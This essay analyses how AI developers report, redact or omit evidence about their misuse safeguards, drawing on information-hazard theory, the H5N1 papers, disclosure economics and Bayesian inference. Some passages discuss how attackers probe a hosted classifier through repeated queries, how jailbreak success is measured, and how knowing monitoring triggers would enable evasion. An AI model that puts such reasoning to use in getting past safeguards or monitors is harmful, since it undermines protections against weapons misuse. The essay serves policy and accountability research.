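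In September, Google DeepMind (2025) issued a third version of its framework, which it said sharpened the definitions of its critical levels. Under this version, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the early-warning threshold for these weapons, even though it did better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of tests of practical biology, and about the same on the Virology Capabilities Test.

Google says the new method considers how much extra harm to expect in the real world, while the old one focused on what the model could do. The new method may well be a better measure, but comparing the two models would require Gemini 3 Pro's result under the old threshold, which Google did not publish.

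### One page on safeguards in the Gemini 3 Pro report

About one of the November report's 25 pages covers safeguards against misuse. Google writes that its protections "may include" filters on users' questions, fine-tuning and the processing of inputs, so readers can't be sure which of these Gemini 3 Pro has. Google says internal and external red teams continually test the protections, including against universal jailbreaks, but it gives no success rates, hours of testing or number of jailbreaks found.

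The Gemini 3 Pro report contains much more on capabilities than on safeguards. The model solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, up from six for the previous generation, but none of 13 newer and more realistic ones. A study with 610 participants measured how well the model could change people's beliefs and behaviour. The report gives no results for the safeguards, although Google says on its *Frontier Safety* web page that its safety reports hold the "full results from our evaluations and mitigation plans".

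Google's defence is that it concluded Gemini 3 Pro was not dangerous enough to reach any critical level. On that view, the safeguards were a precaution, and Google only had to show that the model was below those levels. OpenAI and Anthropic had to argue that their safeguards were sufficient because they could not rule out that their models were dangerous.

This makes the evidence on capabilities more important, but some of that is missing too. Google does not name the outside testers or say how many there were, and they tested an earlier version of the model. They rated its potential for misuse in nuclear and radiological weapons "moderate", the second of four grades, although they thought its answers were not complete or practical enough to help an attacker significantly. Google also cites a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories in which some novices had help from AI models, including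 an older Gemini, and others had only the internet. The trial bears more directly on real-world danger than any written test. Google uses it as part of the evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would not give attackers enough help to cause severe harm, but gives none of the figures.

Google does not mention a longer internal version of the report. It says only that the decision to launch went through its internal processes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Google measured the strength of its safeguards and kept the results private, or has no such measurements.

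### xAI's missing card

xAI had accepted the Seoul commitments too, but when it released Grok 4 in July 2025 it published no system card and no safety test results. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported the reaction of researchers at two competitors. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it reckless. Both worked for rivals, but anyone could check whether xAI had published a card.

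OpenAI's GPT-5 card included some evidence about Grok 4, because SecureBio also tested that model in the biology evaluations it ran for the card. Grok 4 scored 45.8% on the text-only virology test, and GPT-5's main reasoning model scored 46.0%. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Grok 4 scored 51.4% and the GPT-5 model scored 53.7%, both well above the human expert average of 30.8%. OpenAI had judged that its own model needed High-level safeguards. The scores don't show whether Grok 4 would have refused a dangerous request, but they were high enough that this question should have been answered before its launch.

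xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and a risk management framework in August. A card for a faster version followed in September. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company describes a basic refusal policy and reports that warning the model about jailbreaks greatly reduced the success of attacks. It measured the answer rate, which is the share of prohibited requests that the model answered. The rate was 0.00 for plain requests and 0.00 when the user added a jailbreak. In a test of harmful tasks with several steps, the model complied 8% of the time, or 10% with its reasoning switched off.

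A rate of 0.00 can mean anything below 0.5%, or one request in 200. That is low, but an attacker can keep trying. The rate is also little help in estimating how long a determined person would need to find a working jailbreak, which Anthropic's public challenge and OpenAI's API exercise were both meant to measure.

### The four companies compared

| Company | What it published, and when | Misuse safeguards described | Measurements of safeguards | Marked as withheld | Fuller report |
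|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Separate report, with Claude Opus 4 (May) | Classifiers, monitoring, bounty, rapid repair | Block rates, hours to jailbreak, a 24-person trial | General notice and two redactions | Yes |
| OpenAI | Summaries in the system cards, with ChatGPT agent (July) and GPT-5 (August) | Refusal training, classifier and monitor, bans, bounty | Rates for each layer, attacks by outsiders, a trial with novices | General notice; prompt-injection attacks | Yes |
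| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro card three weeks late (April); Deep Think card at launch (August); Gemini 3 Pro report (November) | Filters and fine-tuning, in general terms | None in the Gemini 3 Pro report | Nothing in the Gemini 3 Pro report | Not disclosed |
| xAI | Grok 4 card a month late (August); Grok 4 Fast card (September) | Refusal policy, warnings about jailbreaks | Answer rates | None known | None known |

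Readers can't use these measurements to rank the safeguards. OpenAI chose examples that were likely to defeat its monitor, so the monitor's 16% miss rate on dangerous content can't be compared directly with xAI's answer rate of 0.00. A company that publishes the results of a hard test may look worse than one that publishes the results of an easy test, or none.

The documents changed again in 2026. Google introduced a new kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in April. The new edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has a section on disclosures. Anthropic added rules on redactions to its policy in July. OpenAI added classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity as it writes, according to a summary of the GPT-5.6 card by the security company NeuralTrust. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at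 the Critical level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 framework had set no safeguard standard for that level and required the company to halt development until it had one.

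## The reasons given for withholding safeguard details

Developers have four main reasons for keeping parts of a safeguard report secret. The details could teach someone to make a weapon or show an attacker how to get past the safeguards. They could also give away commercial secrets, or expose material that is private, legally restricted or unfinished. Each reason justifies withholding only some parts of a report. For example, a list of dangerous questions could help an attacker decide what to study, but the percentage of those questions that a classifier blocked could not.

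| Reason | Parts of a report it covers | Parts it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Helps someone make a weapon | Dangerous test questions and answers, the ranking of routes to a weapon, the names of critical steps | Error rates, the number of questions, the size and outcome of trials |
| Helps someone get past a safeguard | Working jailbreaks, weaknesses still awaiting repair, what triggers a review of an account | The kinds of safeguard in use, overall miss rates, testers' hours, how long repairs took |
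| Gives away commercial secrets | Training data, engineering methods, costs | Test results, the level of risk the company accepts |
| Exposes private, legal or unfinished material | Names of testers and customers, contracts, legal advice, early drafts | Totals that identify nobody, analyses that executives used to approve a launch |

### Where developers give these reasons

Anthropic gives all four reasons across its 2025 safeguards report and companion report. OpenAI says in its system card for ChatGPT agent that the details could be useful to attackers. The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold details because of risk or commercial sensitivity, and California's law on frontier AI allows redactions on similar grounds.

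Most of these statements are a sentence or less, too short to weigh the benefits of secrecy against what readers lose. Anthropic and OpenAI also treat two different dangers as one when they refer to information that attackers could use. Instructions for producing a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades, but a way past a classifier stops working once the developer fixes the classifier. There is then much less reason to keep it secret.

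### Information about making weapons

The vocabulary for this reason comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a philosophy paper that catalogues ways true information can cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of its categories apply to safeguard reports. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something that may already be public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, so a hint about the most promising ones can save them a lot of work.

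Few parts of a safeguard report contain a data hazard. The main ones are the dangerous answers that testers got out of the model. The test questions and the threat model are mostly attention hazards, because they can show an attacker what to study and which route to try first even if they contain no secrets. This reason for withholding details can therefore still hold when the facts are already on the internet. Bostrom thought it a mistake to assume that repeating public information can do no further harm.

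The category of attention hazards has no obvious limit. Bostrom warned that if people concentrate on defending against viruses, an enemy may conclude that viruses make especially good weapons. By that standard, developers should never have announced that biology is their main worry. Since they did, their case for secrecy has to rest on narrower details, such as a particular pathogen or step. Bostrom also did not weigh the hazards he listed against the benefits of openness. A developer who calls something an information hazard has identified a possible harm from publishing it, but still has to show that the harm outweighs the benefits.

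Most test results create none of these hazards. Anthropic published its classifiers' score on the internal trial without revealing a single question.

Bostrom gives an argument against marking every cut. An adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. A black bar in a sentence about one organism could help an attacker guess what is under it. This is probably the best case for unmarked omissions, but it applies only to marks that are too precise. When Anthropic labelled the details of all its threat models "internal only", it told readers which kind of evidence was missing without drawing attention to any one route.

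### The H5N1 influenza papers

Biologists faced the same problem in 2011. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each mutated the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread among people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government asked an independent panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), for advice.

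The board recognised that the general finding was important, because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and the experiments confirmed that it could cause a pandemic. But the details would have enabled others to make such a strain. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing both papers without those details, which in Bostrom's terms meant publishing the idea and restricting the data. According to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, the original plan would still have given selected scientists the full information.

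The plan for selected readers met legal obstacles within two months. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 experts, including both lead researchers. The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) reports that they agreed redaction was not viable for these papers, because national and international law made it hard to set up and regulate a system for sharing the details quickly. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) mentions US and Dutch export controls on sensitive information among the obstacles. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that the experts proposed delaying full publication and, in the meantime, extending a voluntary pause in research on new laboratory-modified strains.

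The US board met again on 29 and 30 March and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. The board gave its reasons in *Findings and Recommendations* (NSABB, 2012).

By then, both researchers had revised their papers and supplied new data, and the Department of Health and Human Services had asked the board to consider security information from a classified briefing. The majority concluded that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near future. It also saw more benefit in publishing, because new field data suggested that knowing the specific mutations could help health officials monitor the virus and choose vaccine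 strains. The majority also worried that other countries would think the United States was hiding information they needed, which could damage cooperation against a pandemic.

The six dissenters had the same evidence about Fouchier's paper and came to the opposite conclusion. They thought his modified viruses spread between ferrets and appeared as dangerous as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread. In a leaked letter reported by CIDRAP, one of them, Michael Osterholm, accused US officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to get a reversal. The board's report does not settle that accusation. Experts can therefore disagree about how dangerous a text is even after reading all of it.

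Both papers came out in full in May and June 2012, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*. Publication ended the need for a system to share their details. But the board expected more findings that some researchers would need and the public should not have, so it still urged the US government to create a secure way to share them. It had also advised Fouchier to leave out any additional information that would enable someone to build a virus with both dangerous properties.

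The NSABB majority supported unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant near-term risk, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. By this standard, a list of the questions a beginner needs to answer might warrant secrecy, but a safeguard's miss rate almost certainly would not.

The case for publishing dangerous AI test questions is weaker than the case for publishing the H5N1 mutations was. Health officials in many countries could use the mutations to watch for dangerous strains, whereas very few outsiders need the text of a test question to protect anyone. But a developer can show a safeguard report to a handful of reviewers in one country, which should be easier than sharing data with flu scientists around the world. AI developers also decide for themselves what to publish, whereas the H5N1 researchers had to defend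 their papers before an independent board.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Concern about helping people evade a safeguard raises an older question about how much security should depend on secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked. Only the key, which users could easily change, should need to stay secret.

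Modern encryption follows this principle. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives the example of RSA, a standard system for sending encrypted messages over the internet. Its method is entirely public, and each user hides only a private key. Cryptographers trust RSA largely because it has survived years of attack. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, calls a system that relies on a secret method "brittle", because little protection is left once an attacker learns the method. An attacker who keeps the discovery quiet can exploit it for a long time.

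A classifier has no exact equivalent of a key. Its decisions depend on the numbers it learned in training, and attackers can discover some of its weaknesses by asking questions. A developer can still apply the principle by publishing the kinds of safeguard it uses and how it trains them, while keeping the trained classifier secret. Anthropic largely did this in a research paper on its classifiers.

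Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that attackers will eventually learn how a system works, but developers do not have to publish everything. CERIAS accepts that secrecy can still help by making an attacker do more work, but a safeguard report should not depend on secrecy. A developer could show that its protections work without it by giving skilled testers the full design and publishing how long they took to find a universal jailbreak.

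### Swire's model of disclosure

Computer security experts often say that there is "no security through obscurity", while military planners assume that secrets save lives. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire tried to explain how both could be right by asking how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

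The effect of disclosure on security depends on how much it helps defenders and how much it helps attackers. If it helps mainly defenders, as advocates of open-source software expect, it improves security. If it helps mainly attackers, as revealing the location of a minefield would, secrecy is better. If it helps both, defenders have to find a way to share the information among themselves. If it helps neither much because the information is already public, secrecy achieves little.

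How much disclosure helps attackers depends on what they could find out anyway. In his 2001 draft, Swire identified three factors: how often they can attack, how much they learn each time, and how easily they can tell one another. He gave the example of a pit hidden under leaves. The pit may catch the first intruder, but anyone who survives or watches the fall will avoid it and can warn others. On a computer network, an attacker can try thousands of times with almost no effort and post the results publicly, so a hidden weakness is unlikely to stay hidden.

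A classifier on a public AI model seems to meet all three conditions. Anyone with an account can ask repeated questions, users can usually tell when the model has answered and when something has blocked it, and people share jailbreaks online. They might learn quickly. In the invented example of a classifier that blocked only 45% of questions about one laboratory step, someone who asks two questions has about an 80% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.45²), if each attempt is independent. Hiding the step's name would do little to stop an attacker who already needs help with it. It would do more to stop someone who does not yet know that the step matters, but that is a reason to keep weapons information secret even if the classifier worked perfectly.

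In a blog post on Swire's paper, the security specialist Shostack (2004) found it hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. In his reply, Swire took him to be arguing that an attacker needs only enough information to get started and can work out the rest by trying. Swire agreed that, to the extent that this is true, there is less reason to keep the information secret.

### The case for keeping classifier details secret

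The argument for secrecy starts from the fact that the classifier runs on the developer's own computers. In a mailing-list exchange quoted by Aitel (2004), Swire noted that people may be unable to attack software repeatedly if it runs on someone else's system and they lack continuous access. An AI developer can cut off access by closing an attacker's account. To measure a 6% miss rate to within two percentage points, an attacker would need to ask about 540 dangerous questions, and a developer with effective monitoring should notice well before then. Publishing the miss rate would save the attacker that effort but would not help anyone get a particular question through.

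Attackers also get limited feedback from each attempt. They can see that the model has answered, but a beginner may not know whether the answer is right. In Anthropic's public challenge, participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automated grader to answer the sixth question. Even people who had answered seven of the eight questions needed at least three hours of active work for the last one. A real attacker has no such grader, which is a good reason to withhold the grading criteria and the model answers, since they would provide the missing feedback.

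The case for secrecy is stronger on the defenders' side of Swire's model. He concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when many separate users have to protect themselves, no one can inform only the friendly ones, and no central authority can put the defences in place. Packaged software fits this description, because its maker has to tell a huge number of customers to install a repair and can hardly hide the flaw from attackers while doing so. A developer with a hosted classifier can repair it for every user at once without explaining the flaw to them.

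A developer can also keep changing its defences. Swire imagined a defender who fills in old pits and digs new ones between attacks, so an intruder's map soon goes out of date. Retraining a classifier has a similar effect, and Anthropic's test on older and newer attacks suggests it can work well. But retraining makes old reports less dangerous to publish, because the weaknesses they describe may no longer exist.

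Secrecy is most justified for account monitoring. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which can record an intruder many times without revealing where it is. A classifier that blocks an answer is like the pit, because the attacker sees it work, while monitoring that checks conversations afterwards is more like the camera. Attackers might never discover by trial and error what triggers a review, but if they knew the triggers, they could avoid them. Anthropic discloses that it monitors traffic in this way, but it does not publish the triggers or how often the monitoring catches misuse. The triggers should stay secret, but a detection rate from a test would not reveal how to avoid detection. A very low rate might encourage attackers, although it would also be a serious reason to doubt the safeguards.

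These arguments justify withholding working jailbreaks, unrepaired weaknesses, and details of monitoring, but not the system's overall performance. Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, described a similar dispute over telephone networks. American telephone companies had to report large outages to a regulator, and the Department of Homeland Security wanted the reports kept secret because it feared that terrorists could use them to choose targets. Schneier, a security expert, thought that secrecy usually provides only a false sense of security. An outage report can at least reveal a vulnerable place, but a classifier's overall miss rate doesn't reveal any specific weakness. Swire adds that openness can make a system's owner more accountable, and a developer that publishes its miss rate has more reason to improve it.

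### Commercial secrets

A developer may have business reasons for secrecy even when publication would not make anyone less safe. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats the effect of disclosure on security as largely independent of its effect on the organisation's competitive position. A company may therefore prefer to hide information that society would be better off having. In his 2001 draft, Swire argued that companies with monopoly power are likely to hide more about their systems than is good for society.

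If a rival copied Anthropic's method of retraining classifiers, Anthropic might lose an advantage, but the rival's model would become harder to misuse. But companies may spend less on safeguards if competitors can copy the results for free. This could justify keeping training data or engineering details secret, especially if they please customers by helping a classifier block fewer harmless questions. It does not explain why a company would withhold the number of jailbreaks its testers found, since a rival could not use that number to build anything.

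A company can still lose customers over a poor result. Bostrom calls this an embarrassment hazard and notes that damage to a brand can cost a firm billions of dollars. No developer gives embarrassment as a reason for cutting something from a safeguard report. But a company could avoid it by labelling a poor result proprietary, and readers who see only the label could not tell. Labels can also be wrong by mistake, and METR later found mislabelled reasons when it read an unredacted report.

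A company that relied on the commercial exception in the Seoul commitments would have to consider how much the public would benefit from disclosure, and that benefit is unusually large when the information shows whether a safeguard works.

### Private, legal and unfinished material

Some information should stay private regardless of what it reveals about safety. Testers may not want their names linked to weapons research, and contracts may forbid a developer from describing a partner's systems. The law may also bar developers from sharing certain details, as export controls could have barred the H5N1 researchers.

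Publishing the names of customers who use a model without the normal classifiers would breach their privacy and show attackers whom to target. Anthropic considers the possibility that an attacker could steal such a customer's API key, the credential that gives the customer's software access to the model. Publishing only the number of these customers would identify nobody and would help readers judge how many ways there are around the classifiers. Anthropic describes how it vets these customers but doesn't say how many it has approved.

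A good reason to withhold early drafts and records of internal arguments is that people need room to disagree before they reach a conclusion. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets US interest rates. It found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts of the committee's meetings discouraged dissent and seemed to lower the quality of debate. Safety staff might likewise be less willing to argue against a launch if they expected every draft to become public.

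The protection should not last indefinitely. If executives relied on an analysis when they approved a launch, it was complete enough to affect the public, even if staff planned to refine it. The developer could publish the main result with a warning about the uncertainty, as Anthropic did with its 24-person trial. If the numbers are too unreliable for that, the developer could say what the analysis is about and when it expects to finish.

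## What a reader can infer from a report with parts missing

A critic can dismiss public safeguard reports without accusing anyone of lying. The company that wants to release the model chooses most of the tests, sets the pass marks and decides which results to publish. If some results are poor, it can usually publish others that are true and favourable. Readers would then see much the same report whether the safeguards were strong or weak, so it should not change their minds about the safeguards. On this view, Anthropic's 25-page report is no stronger evidence than Google's one-page report.

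This conclusion follows only if developers with strong and weak safeguards publish the same things. If their documents differ even slightly, a reader can learn something. The reader can work out how much by using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given evidence.

### How much a favourable summary is worth

In this invented example, a reader is 60% confident that a model's safeguards are adequate. The reader expects developers with adequate safeguards to publish a favourable summary 95% of the time, and developers with inadequate safeguards to do so 80% of the time, because they can leave out their worst results or average them with better ones.

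Out of 1,000 such developers, 600 have adequate safeguards, and 570 of them publish a favourable summary. Of the 400 with inadequate safeguards, 320 also publish one. So 570 of the 890 favourable summaries come from developers with adequate safeguards, and reading one should raise the reader's confidence that a developer's safeguards are adequate from 60% to only 64%. An unfavourable summary would change that confidence much more, lowering it from 60% to 27%, because developers of either kind rarely publish one.

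The critic is therefore nearly right about summaries like this one. How much a reader can learn from a favourable statement depends on how much harder it is to make truthfully when the safeguards are weak. Almost any developer could write that testing revealed some gaps, which it has since addressed, but far fewer could report, as Anthropic did, that only four of 339 people got through all the questions in a public challenge. If 80% of developers with adequate safeguards could publish such a result, but only 20% of the others could, it would raise the reader's confidence that the safeguards are adequate from 60% to 86%.

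A specific number helps a reader only if it describes the right system, and that challenge tested older classifiers than the ones Anthropic deployed. Unflattering details can also help, because a company cutting everything awkward would probably have cut the scores that contradict its own claim about degraded answers. Their presence is a reason to trust the rest of the report a little more.

### What an independent reviewer adds

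Suppose an external reviewer reads the full version, and endorses adequate safeguards 90% of the time and inadequate ones 30% of the time. Among developers with a favourable summary, the reviewer endorses 513 of the 570 with adequate safeguards and 96 of the 320 with inadequate ones. An endorsement therefore raises the reader's confidence that a developer's safeguards are adequate from 64% to 84%. If the reviewer refuses to endorse them, that confidence falls to 20%.

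This calculation assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the company's, so that among developers with equally good safeguards, a favourable summary does not make an endorsement more likely. A reviewer who relies on the company's test results may repeat its mistakes. If the reviewer accepts the company's favourable verdict half the time and judges independently the other half, an endorsement raises confidence to only 72%. If the reviewer always accepts it, confidence stays at 64%.

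Readers therefore need to know who the reviewer is, who paid, what the reviewer saw and whether the company could block publication. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report AI evaluations, found that most existing reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had. These details may soon matter more. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House SI Force, an AI task force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Readers can't assume that an auditor hired by the developer is independent, though it may be.

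### Why silence should count as bad news

A reader can also apply Bayes's rule to what a developer leaves out. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, buyers should assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. Economists call this result unravelling.

Suppose the quality of developers' safeguards is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each developer knows its own quality and can prove it without any loss, but cannot lie. If all of them stay silent, readers will assume the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 gains by publishing. Once those developers publish, the silent ones average 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 has a reason to publish too. This repeats until every developer except the worst has a reason to publish.

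Redactions would do readers little harm if disclosure had no downside for AI companies and readers knew when a company had a result to disclose. Readers could then treat any missing result as a failure, and companies with good results would publish them to avoid that suspicion.

### How a real cost of disclosure protects weak developers

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, showed that unravelling stops partway if disclosure is costly. If disclosure costs c, in the same units as quality, a developer of quality q that publishes ends up with q − c. A silent developer ends up with the quality readers assume it has.

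Developers whose quality is below some threshold t stay silent, so readers assume that a silent developer has the average quality of that group, t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

| Cost of disclosure (c) | Share of developers that stay silent | Quality readers assume for silent developers |
|---|---|---|
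| 0 | Practically none | 0 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 or more | All | 0.5 |

If publishing carries a penalty of 0.3, a developer whose nearly useless safeguards score 0.05 gets the same rating as one whose safeguards score 0.55. The better developer stays silent because publishing would leave it with only 0.25. A genuine information hazard therefore helps developers with weak safeguards, because readers who know that a responsible company might withhold a result can no longer assume that silence means the safeguards are weak.

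Disclosing an information hazard mostly harms the public, and a developer weighs that harm only as far as it cares about it or expects blame for it. Disclosing commercially sensitive information harms the developer directly. Readers see the same redaction in both cases and have to guess how much disclosure would harm the developer, so a developer can gain by exaggerating that harm. Suppose readers believe the harm is 0.3 when it is really 0.1. They rate silent developers at 0.3, so every developer below 0.4 prefers silence, although the true average of that group is only 0.2.

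The facts in a safeguard report differ in how much harm publishing them could do. A reader can infer little from a redaction that hides the name of a critical laboratory step, but should be more suspicious when a developer withholds something that would do almost no harm if published, such as a classifier's overall miss rate.

Unmarked omissions weaken even this inference, because the developer may never have run the test. Suppose disclosure has no drawbacks, but half of all developers, good and bad alike, have not measured their safeguards, and readers cannot tell which half. The unmeasured developers average 0.5, which raises the average of the silent group. Developers who did measure can then hide any result below a threshold t that satisfies t² + 2t − 1 = 0, or about 0.41. So about 41% of developers with a result would keep it to themselves, even with no drawback to disclosing it. Marking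 the figure as redacted would remove this protection by confirming that a result exists. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro has no such marks and no safeguard results, so readers cannot tell from it whether Google has results it did not publish.

### Missing reasoning in evaluation reports

Companies could easily publish some of what critics want. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website, examined what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about their models' dangerous capabilities, which determine whether the models need strong safeguards at all. His main complaint was that the companies reported high scores and concluded that the models were below a danger threshold, usually without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

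OpenAI published results from four biology tests of its o3 model. The model did well on the first and matched or substantially beat human experts on the others, yet OpenAI judged it below the High threshold. OpenAI did not say what result would have changed that judgment. Google DeepMind gave scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

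Stein-Perlman also doubted that the companies had tried hard enough to bring out what their models could do. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. On part of another test of such skills, Anthropic scored its Claude Sonnet 3.6 model at 0.21, while METR had scored it at 0.51. Anthropic had cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman accepted there might be a good reason for the gap but thought Anthropic should have given it.

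He acknowledged that he chose these examples because they were bad, so they can't show how common the problem is. He also acknowledged that some of the companies' choices might be better justified than their summaries suggest. But anyone with the same reports can check his main complaint, and what he asks for carries little risk. A company could state which score would have worried it without publishing any dangerous questions. OpenAI made the same omission in a report on safeguards when it didn't state the pass mark for its reasoning monitor.

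*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports more systematically, checking them against STREAM, a framework for reporting tests of this kind. It recommended that developers become more transparent where their reporting is still limited.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed count of what companies disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics from training data to whistleblower policies. Two team members scored each indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team then let companies respond, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

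The final average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. The fall is hard to interpret because the team also made the test stricter and more up to date. Fifty-five of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions the change of criteria in its summary but still describes individual companies as significantly less transparent than before.

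Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. This is some evidence against unravelling in practice, because if customers and investors treated every gap in disclosure as bad news, the leading companies would have a strong reason to fill the easy ones.

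Five indicators cover the measures a developer takes after training to reduce risk and its protections against theft of the model. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the scoring sheet for Claude 4, shows that Anthropic earned four of the five points. The scorers gave one of those points for publishing how well its measures work, even though Anthropic had published no results for some of them, including those against chemical risks. The index records whether a company disclosed something, so a point for effectiveness does not mean the scorers found the safeguards effective.

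Anthropic lost the fifth point because outsiders could not reproduce its tests. It replied that it keeps some tests private because they contain information that could create safety risks, and because it does not want them to end up in training data. The second reason is separate from misuse and commercial secrecy. It is a sound reason to withhold the questions, but not the results, because a model that has seen the questions in training may score well by remembering the answers.

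Anthropic also lost a point on outside testing before release. It had named the testers but not disclosed the terms they worked under, which readers would need to judge the testers' independence.

Other companies gave Wan and colleagues different reasons for not taking part. One did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy to prepare a report. A third said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell mainly to businesses, though the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, are all such companies.

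### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices. For the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts reviewed evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the results as a sign that the industry's voluntary safety system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

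The experts found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. One wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Where outsiders did test models, the institute thought that payments from developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limited the testers' independence. A reader needs to know about such payments to decide how much weight to give an endorsement, though payment alone does not show that a tester was biased, because skilled testing is expensive and someone has to fund it.

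The grades warrant some caution. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot fully reconstruct how a company got its mark. One indicator under information sharing measures a policy position more than openness, because it records whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

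More basically, the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims independently and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also can't easily tell a company with poor safeguards from one that says little about good ones. A good grade should raise a reader's confidence less than the independent reviewer in the example did, because the experts and the reader are working largely from the same public documents, and counting both would use the same evidence twice.

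A survey of the companies adds some information, but it can't reveal the withheld parts of their reports. In its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), used for an earlier edition of the index, the Future of Life Institute told companies not to send confidential information because it would publish their answers. When the institute asked who had tested Claude Opus 4 before release, Anthropic pointed to its own system cards and transparency web pages.

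### What outsiders can test without the report

Outsiders can also test the product directly by attacking it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the AI safety company Gray Swan has launched a public tracker covering 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. This matters for Anthropic's and OpenAI's arguments, which assume an attacker who keeps trying for weeks or months. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it also works with developers, including OpenAI, which used its platform to test GPT-5, so readers have reason to question its independence too.

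Tests like these are better at refuting a safeguard claim than at confirming one. If a developer says that universal jailbreaks take skilled people dozens of hours to find, and several outsiders each find one in an afternoon, the claim is probably false. If a team fails to find one in 40 hours, a more skilled team might still succeed, or the same team might have succeeded after 60. The result can also go out of date when the developer changes its classifiers.

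Outsiders can also check some promises about repairs. Someone who reports a jailbreak can retry it daily until it stops working, then compare the delay with Anthropic's estimate that it could often make its faster repairs within 1 to 10 days. This measures the response to one reported jailbreak, but not how long unreported jailbreaks last.

Outsiders also need an expert to check whether the answers they get are correct, and they risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. One of Wan and colleagues' indicators is whether a developer has disclosed its policy on legal action against people who test its models in good faith.

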